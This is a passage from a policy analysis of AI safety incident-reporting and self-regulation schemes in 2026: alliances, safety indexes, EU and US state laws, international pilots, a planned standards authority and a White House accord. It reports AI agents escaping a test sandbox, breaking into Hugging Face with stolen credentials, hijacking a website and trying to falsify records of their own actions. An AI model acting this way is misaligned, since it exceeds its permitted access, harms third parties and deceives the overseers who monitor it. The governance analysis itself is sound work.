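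Nvidia has political interests as well. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that the company was trying "to get in front of this conversation" about AI regulation, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance also campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, calls them "foundational to secure AI". The draft would apply the same process to open and proprietary systems, and a serious incident involving an open model would test that promise.

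### The developers that have not joined

Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon, belong to the alliance. Microsoft was a founding member, as was SpaceXAI, which is outside the Forum (Sutherland, 2026, *Organizations Pledge Cooperation in Open Secure AI Alliance*). Amazon joined by early August. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members in October. These four include the two developers whose models had carried out the attacks that prompted the alliance's proposal.

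If OpenAI and Anthropic did not take part, SAFE could still get some information about their models from others. A bank that used one of their agents, or a victim, could report what the agent had done. The bank could also supply its prompts and a record of the tools the agent used. But it could not explain how the developer had trained the model, and it might not have the model's full reasoning. SAFE would also learn nothing from the developers' internal tests, where the most capable models appear first.

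When someone asked Weatherford why OpenAI was not a member, he said the Linux Foundation still had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet, but he did not say that OpenAI had applied. Opposition to open models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, and both have released open models. They may prefer to share through the Forum, where far fewer companies would learn about their failures.

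A large membership makes it easier to hide the source of a report about an off-the-shelf agent, because many members might use that agent. It would give little anonymity to a developer testing an unreleased frontier model, since few other members could have produced that developer's report.

### A draft without a start date

The alliance was still asking for comments on SAFE in early September. It has not announced final rules, an opening date or a list of companies that have agreed to report. The alliance continued to grow, but joining it does not commit a company to SAFE. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced in October that the software company had joined. It discusses open tools and shared security practices but does not mention SAFE.

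The alliance has made more visible progress on software. On December 1 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the tools combine shared definitions of risk with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. Companies can contribute to a project like this without disclosing security incidents caused by their own agents.

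## Questionnaires, ratings and mandatory reports to governments

Governments and nonprofits can gather safety information from developers that have not joined SAFE or the Frontier Model Forum. Either can send every company the same questionnaire, and a legislature can require reports. Other developers benefit only if some of this information reaches them in a form they can use.

### Voluntary answers to governments

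Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that did. The government had named the topics, including model testing, protection of model weights and reporting of vulnerabilities, so a company could compare its policy with a rival's, although each company chose how much to disclose.

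Companies might disclose more in confidence. The same year, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* outlined a voluntary pilot in which developers would report on each major training run to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A report would cover the computing power, the type, number and location of the chips, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Developers would ideally submit a first version at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. A manager and two technical experts would study the reports and advise the rest of the government. Other developers would benefit only indirectly, through any standards or guidelines that followed.

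Mulani and Whittlestone kept the plan voluntary partly to limit the burden on companies. They warned that mandatory or duplicate requests could reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. To keep companies from avoiding tests that might reveal risks, they suggested promises about how the government would use the information, perhaps including protection from liability.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an international questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Developers answer the same questions about how they manage risks and make decisions, and the OECD publishes the answers. In September 2025 it also published a synthesis of them, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls one of the first comparative views of companies' governance and risk management.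 Because the answers are public, the questionnaire is better suited to sharing general practices than accounts of break-ins.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, goes further and grades the companies. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

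FLI's staff collected company documents, test results and news reports up to June 3. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies and only three were about internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. Seven outside experts in AI and governance then graded the evidence. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade.

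Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, although it had answered before. Five of eight companies took part in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
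| OpenAI | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, but one passage of the index lists its grade as a C+.

The grades partly measure openness. FLI acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey, so a company can improve its grade without making its models safer. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could share a great deal about its safety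 practices without supporting that policy.

### What the index could learn

The index is least informative about information security. FLI could not judge how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It looked instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models create, but a company can test a model's hacking skills thoroughly and still guard its weights badly.

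The evidence on incident handling consists mostly of promises and publicly known cases. Asked about incident response in a 2025 survey, OpenAI wrote that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs", according to *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Another developer could not change its own practices based on that answer. In the 2026 edition, graders credited Alibaba Cloud with properly addressing an incident in which an agent had acted without permission. FLI stopped collecting evidence more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect it.

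The index is more useful on how companies make decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. Graders found no board power over deployment decisions in Meta's safety framework, and no defined decision-making authority at xAI. Anthropic has a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. A company could use these findings to check its own rules, but they don't show how the companies made actual launch decisions.

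OpenAI indicated that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model had been in broad use within the company for a period. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use. OpenAI's disclosure is specific enough for others to act on. A developer with the same practice could move its outside tests earlier, and has good reason to after the July attack, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

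FLI publishes the completed surveys in full, so companies can read their rivals' answers without an intermediary deciding what to pass on. But companies have no reason to tell FLI anything they would hide from a rival. FLI also cannot verify their answers and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

### Reports under European and Chinese rules

Laws can reach companies that ignore surveys. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

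- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code adds deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates and a final report. This gives the authorities early notice without requiring the company to know the cause at once.

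Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. The regime doesn't require developers to share lessons with each other routinely, so the AI Office could learn of the same weakness at two companies while a third remained unaware of it.

In China, by contrast, a 2023 rule requires providers of generative AI to stop, correct and promptly report illegal content or misuse, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The rule less clearly applies to a model that escapes from a test without producing illegal content or being misused.

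### Reports under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.
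- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to bring out such deception.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Members of the public may also report incidents.

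Large developers must separately send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are normally due every three months, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes that a developer may set another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover the same subject as FLI's three questions on internal deployment. They could be franker than the survey answers, because a developer can tell the state about an unreleased model without telling its competitors.

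Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. The state can pass incident reports to other officials, but it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. These rules protect the reports more strongly than a Traffic Light Protocol label would.

Other developers get an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The report may show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not which models pose the threat (CalMatters, 2025).

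The delay and lack of detail matter more to other developers than the missing names. If a company reports an incident in February, its rivals may not learn of it from the state until the following January. They could not learn from a count of loss-of-control incidents, for example, that an agent had reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages. The office could describe that weakness without naming the company, if its staff judged that publication would not help attackers.

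### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a wider trigger for incident reports than California's SB 53. It covered a model acting on its own, an escape of model weights or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. So a developer might have had to report an event before anyone died. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53 but kept the shorter reporting deadline.

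### Applying the rules to the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

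The official view is easy to understand on the first three grounds, because the attack caused no known deaths or injuries and no catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is less certain, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. METR also found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. Officials could still have concluded that this did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

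If the office includes only incidents that meet the legal definition, the state's first annual report, for 2026, will leave out that year's best-known AI incident. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of the German case from Reuters in September.

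Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A small number of reports would not show whether companies were complying, because they might be hiding reportable incidents or might not have had any.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

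European rules did better at getting information to a government. Zaheed Kara reviewed the European and American state regimes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the nonprofit research center GovAI. He notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU did not require an independent investigation, and other developers learned the details from the reports that OpenAI and its invited investigators published.

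### GovAI's proposed changes

Kara recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In 2026, agents caused serious incidents during evaluations, before the developers had decided whether to sell the models. A rule that applied only after release would not cover such incidents, and the next company to run the same test might not learn from them.

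A lower harm threshold would also help, whether or not companies must report near misses. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents entered another company's servers and used stolen credentials, which is more than a near miss. California could require reports of such intrusions without requiring companies to report every alarming test result.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on what data developers must preserve. The July attack shows why both matter. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents' operator immediately, OpenAI could have begun containing them sooner. METR later had to work from transcripts that lacked exact times.

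GovAI's proposal would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including some near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. This would give a government a role similar to INPO's, but the agency would need staff who could turn a confidential report into a technical warning. California's reports go to an emergency-management office, and the law lets that office accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard instead, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

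### The risk of asking for too much

GovAI would legally require companies to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for most of them, so that companies keep sharing early signs of trouble, and warns that too many minor reports can hide the serious ones.

An engineer who notices an AI agent probing a blocked connection may want to ask a counterpart at another company whether it has happened there too. Under a broad reporting law, her lawyers may tell her to wait while they decide whether the event is reportable, because the conversation would show when the company knew about it. The government might eventually receive a carefully worded report, but the other company might not get a quick, candid warning.

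But events in 2026 give reason to doubt that voluntary channels are enough. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the public didn't hear about it until later. OpenAI may have warned the Forum's other members privately, but neither OpenAI nor the Forum has reported such a warning. If the law lets a company decide whether to report near misses, a government can't tell whether the company is sharing them in confidence or not sharing them at all.

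To counter the loss of candor, GovAI suggests testing *safe harbors*, which would protect companies from some consequences if they reported early and honestly. Safe harbors would offer companies little under SB 53, which penalizes them for violating its requirements, such as by failing to report, and not for the incident itself. Protection from lawsuits would be worth more to companies but harder to justify, because victims would lose claims for compensation.

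A narrower rule could partly address both concerns. The law could require a short notice whenever an agent reached a system outside its developer's control, and make reporting voluntary for attempts that the developer's own barriers stopped. The developer would have longer to explain the cause, as under the European code, which would address the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable analysis. The rule would not require developers to report the failed attempts that GovAI wants regulators to see, so a safe harbor might be most useful for those.

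### Which information governments could share with each other

A model's developers, users and victims may be in different countries, so governments may need to warn each other. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models, and these institutes formed an international network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks what the British and American institutes, which have the best access to frontier developers, should share with the others.

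Thurnherr uses two tests to sort information that would be useful to share into three tiers. The first is whether it could contain a company's proprietary information, and the second is whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security.

| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the whole network |
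| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, results for released models, forecasts of capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Reports of cyber incidents at developers, test results before release, model weights | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

Information can change tiers over time. A test result for an unreleased model is in the top tier because a leak could help competitors or a rival state. After release, the same result moves to the gray area. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but other institutes may learn about a danger only when the model is already available in their countries.

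The scheme also protects future access to information. If the British institute passed a developer's secrets to a dozen partners, the developer might stop cooperating, and the institute could do little about it because it has no legal powers. Governments that receive mandatory reports face less of this risk, though a company could still respond by reporting only the minimum the law requires.

Thurnherr puts incident definitions in her easiest tier and detailed reports of break-ins in her hardest. She accepts that institutes could share less detailed versions of those reports. An institute might tell its partners that agents can escape through a certain type of package server, but leave out the developer's name and network layout. However, a partner that wanted to confirm the weakness would soon ask for those details.

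### Singapore's pilot and the Paris text

AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial of international AI incident reporting on October 28, 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incidents and on what information to share. They would then explore how to collect and exchange this information securely, before considering a wider system.

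Wong modeled the idea on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. Those failures may not trigger any existing duty to report. If a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Finland both found that the same agent ignored a limit on its access, each might think the case too minor to publicize, but a shared system could connect their reports.

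Users are more anonymous than developers because there are so many of them, and they can report a failure without the developer's cooperation. However, they see only released products and usually can't tell what caused a problem. A national agency might identify a pattern in their reports and still need the developer to explain it. The pilot is also only a proposal. Once countries agree on categories, they will face the harder decision of whether to trust each other with information about real incidents.

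In a text initiated by French President Emmanuel Macron and announced in Paris on November 9, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent assessments and better incident reporting. According to Libnanews (2026), the developers agreed to share information about known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

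The directory could be useful to developers outside the industry's groups. It might show, for example, that several models fail the same test for loss of control. But someone has to decide which results are too sensitive to include, and the most useful results may also help attackers the most. If developers make that decision, they could withhold embarrassing results by calling them sensitive. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable and no penalties, so a company that submitted nothing would face only criticism.

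## The planned industry standards authority and the White House accord

Companies could also write common safety rules themselves and have outsiders check compliance. A self-regulatory organization is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one for frontier AI. Later that month, they and three other companies signed a separate accord at the White House, in which each promised to have its own safety controls audited.

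### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. He wrote that its funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to hire first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale computing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay of September 12.

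The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

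On September 24 The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, the plan gave it four main functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
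- specifying how companies should carry out the safety pledges they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and auditing firms

Work on the pledges could be the most useful of these. Many developers have promised to protect their model weights, for example, but such a general promise is hard to check. A standard could state how many employees may copy the weights, who approves each copy and how often an outsider must try to steal them. An auditor could then check whether a company had met those requirements.

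Tests before release would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, but the incident rules could cover such a case. The plan describes rules for reporting incidents, but it is unclear whether the authority would also receive the reports. Unless it did, other developers would learn nothing from the authority about a particular incident. But if the authority collected reports, companies that also joined SAFE might have to report the same event twice, possibly under different definitions.

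### Disputes over testing and membership

Some members of the working group want the authority to run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the testing. One sensible split would leave CAISI the tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear weapons, and give the authority the rest. Otherwise, a developer might have to prepare each model for two sets of testers and would be tempted to publicize the more favorable result.

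Membership is just as unsettled. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the working group expected the first round to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This would spare smaller developers some expense, but three companies would decide when their competitors' models need testing.

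The working group had also discussed possible leaders, though it had not approached all of them. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are experts in the subject. But if Barnes advised a body that certifies auditors, she would help write the qualifications for her own organization, so the authority would need a rule on when advisers must step aside.

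The authority does not appear to have opened. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but none of the three companies and no major news organization has confirmed it. In December all three companies agreed to coordinate their work on the White House accord through the Frontier Model Forum, which would be surprising if they already had their own standards body.

### How FINRA gets brokers to obey

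FINRA is a private nonprofit, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund most of its work.

FINRA's examiners visit every brokerage at least once every four years and riskier firms more often. If FINRA suspects that a firm steers retired customers into risky funds to earn higher commissions, the examiners can demand emails and trading records and question brokers under oath. They cannot issue a subpoena, but FINRA can bar people from the industry for refusing to answer. If the examiners find a violation, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel may fine or suspend the firm, or expel it, which ends its business with the public.

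The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's new rules generally need SEC approval after a public comment period. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body to put a company out of business on its own authority. The same objection would apply if Congress let an AI authority keep models off the market without an agency to review its decisions.

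### What a voluntary authority would lack

Stan reports that the planned authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. Without legislation, it could have only the powers its members give it by contract.

| | FINRA | A voluntary AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | A company may refuse to join, or leave |
| Examinations | Members must hand over records and testify | Examiners see what members have agreed to show |
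| Penalties | Fines, suspension, and expulsion from the business | Fines set by contract, or loss of membership |
| Supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None, unless the members invite it |
| Antitrust law | Courts have exempted some conduct that the SEC supervises closely | Applies in full |

Contracts could supply part of what is missing. For instance, members could agree to unannounced visits and deposit money they would forfeit for a serious violation. But a company can resign when the rules become expensive, which is when they are most needed. If the authority told a member to hold back a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop, the member could leave, release the model and say that the test was flawed. A long notice period would help a little, because the rules would still bind the company for a year or so after it resigned.

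Leaving would be harder if customers and insurers relied on membership. A bank might buy only certified models, or an insurer might charge uncertified developers more, just as the nuclear industry's insurer charges more for plants that INPO rates poorly. Government agencies could also buy only certified models, without new legislation. None of this would stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use, because such a model has no buyers.

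FINRA's record also shows that compulsory powers work only within their scope. FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business outside its jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business and also missed the fraud. An AI authority would make the equivalent mistake if it examined the models that companies sell but overlooked the ones they use internally.

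### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signers include the heads of Meta and Nvidia, whose opposition had helped stall the executive order.

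Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on dates.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
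| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

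The promise about hacking follows the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed over the summer. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers unreleased models, which pre-release tests would miss.

The internal team and the board committee could help with another problem that came to light the same week. The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face and were ignored, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under the accord, a team with such a concern could take it to directors instead of relying on the executives who wanted to move faster. How much the directors could do depends on their powers, which differ between companies.

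The December dates are in an awkward order because the companies agreed to hire auditors a month before they had to have minimum standards for the controls those auditors would examine. Financial auditors check accounts against written accounting rules. Without equivalent rules, an AI auditor can report that a company follows its own procedures but has little basis for calling them inadequate. The gap may not matter much, since an auditor needs time to prepare, but the companies set no date for a first audit. The commitment on the board committee is also weaker than the rest, as the companies only "will aim" to have it meet.

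None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and there is no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but says it left some questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

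Pascal is right that a moral duty only weakly binds companies with so much money at stake. Still, it is easier to hold a company to a specific public promise than to a vague one. If a company had no auditor in January, journalists and investors could ask why. Regulators can also sometimes treat a false statement about safety as deception.

### What passes between the companies

Signatories have to share very little information with one another. The team running the controls at each company reports its findings to that company's own directors. The accord's opening sentence fits this design because it makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

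The exception is a promise to meet regularly and develop safety standards and best practices. In December the signatories agreed to coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed that standards are needed for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The Forum's membership does not match the accord's. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not among the six companies in the Forum's information-sharing pilot, while Amazon and Microsoft took part in the pilot but did not sign. Nvidia and xAI could therefore help write an audit standard without access to the jailbreaks and other weaknesses that Forum members share with each other.

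Companies can still use a standard to share a lesson. Suppose an auditor finds that one company's internal team cannot see the logs from training runs, so it would miss an agent misbehaving during them. The company could propose a rule that every internal team must have those logs. Other companies would then fix the same gap without hearing what had gone wrong or at which company. They might guess who proposed the rule and why, but a proposal is much less embarrassing than an incident report, and the company can present it as general good practice.

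This is slow and works only for lessons that can be stated as a general rule. The company must also be willing to propose the rule, because the auditor reports to the board and has no duty to tell anyone else. The standards would also have to avoid release dates, where antitrust law is strictest.

The December meeting touched on discoveries by American AI companies with implications for the encryption that protects much of the world's data. Officials and companies publicly repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but neither news account of the meeting mentions an exchange of the technical details.

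### Who audits the auditors

A safety audit provides little assurance if the company can choose a lenient auditor. If one audit firm is known to pass everybody, companies in a hurry will hire it, and stricter firms will lose business until they lower their standards. Accreditation is meant to prevent this by setting qualifications that every auditor must meet and removing auditors that do poor work.

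American accounting had a similar problem. Accounting firms largely reviewed each other's work until Arthur Andersen, one of the biggest, approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. In 2002 Congress created a separate board, under the SEC, to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. The accounting firms had the expertise to review each other, but each depended on clients who preferred a favorable report, and each reviewing firm knew that another firm would soon review it. An AI authority funded and run by developers would have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies being audited would decide who was fit to audit them.

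Two California bills take different approaches. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and their developers. A certified developer could then have used its certification as a defense if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. This would have given companies a stronger reason to seek certification than anything in the White House accord. It would also have made a certifier's mistakes more harmful, because people injured by a carelessly certified model could have lost their legal claims.

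The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrollment is a weaker check than accreditation because it identifies auditors without establishing whether they can find a hidden flaw in a model's training. It would still create a record, making it harder for an auditor with a string of complaints to start afresh with new clients.

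Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as whether a company's whistleblowing channel works. They are less suited to models, because a developer may release several between audits and an agent can cause an incident in days. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic cover the time between audits better, but no law requires them.

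These measures would work best together, because an annual audit needs qualified auditors and the auditors need criteria to check against. OpenAI has supported an effort to provide such criteria, the Appia Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to assess AI models and products. The criteria would be open, so a small developer could read them without joining anything.

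In June 2026 OpenAI also proposed making these rules national through "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main features of state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, and then bar the states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes the plan, which would also strengthen CAISI. Companies would benefit from following one set of rules instead of several, and annual audits could spread nationwide. The risk is that Congress would freeze the rules at the level the states had reached by 2026, leaving states unable to try something stricter if the audits proved too lax.

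### Expertise, speed and a stalled Congress

Supporters of industry rules first cite the companies' expertise. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and governments struggle to match the salaries of those who have. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a self-regulatory organization for AI under a federal agency. Industry funding would let it pay market wages. Companies would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write its audit rules, much as utilities lend employees to INPO. These staff would bring current knowledge and return with a better understanding of what other companies do, though their employers would want limits on what they discussed.

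An industry body that doesn't need a regulator's approval can also change its rules quickly. The SEC can take up to 240 days to review a contentious FINRA rule, and a jailbreak test could be useless by then. But without a regulator, the authority would lack the supervision that makes FINRA credible. As a compromise, it could update technical tests immediately and need an agency's approval only to change who must be tested or what happens after a failure.

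An industry body may be the only way for companies to get common rules in 2027. Trump opposes new federal legislation, Congress is at an impasse, and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI. But an industry body could also become a reason not to legislate. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by founding a new organization, which may not solve the problem. The accord leaves room for later legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps", but it doesn't commit anyone to support a bill.

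Mark also argues that competition discourages safety work. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund the next one. If every developer must run the same tests, none falls behind by doing so. This is a good argument for compulsory rules, and Mark's plan accordingly has a government agency behind it. It is a much weaker argument for a voluntary authority with three founders. They would still face delays that xAI or a Chinese developer could avoid, so each would still be tempted to cut its tests short.

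### Weak enforcement and the charge of a cartel

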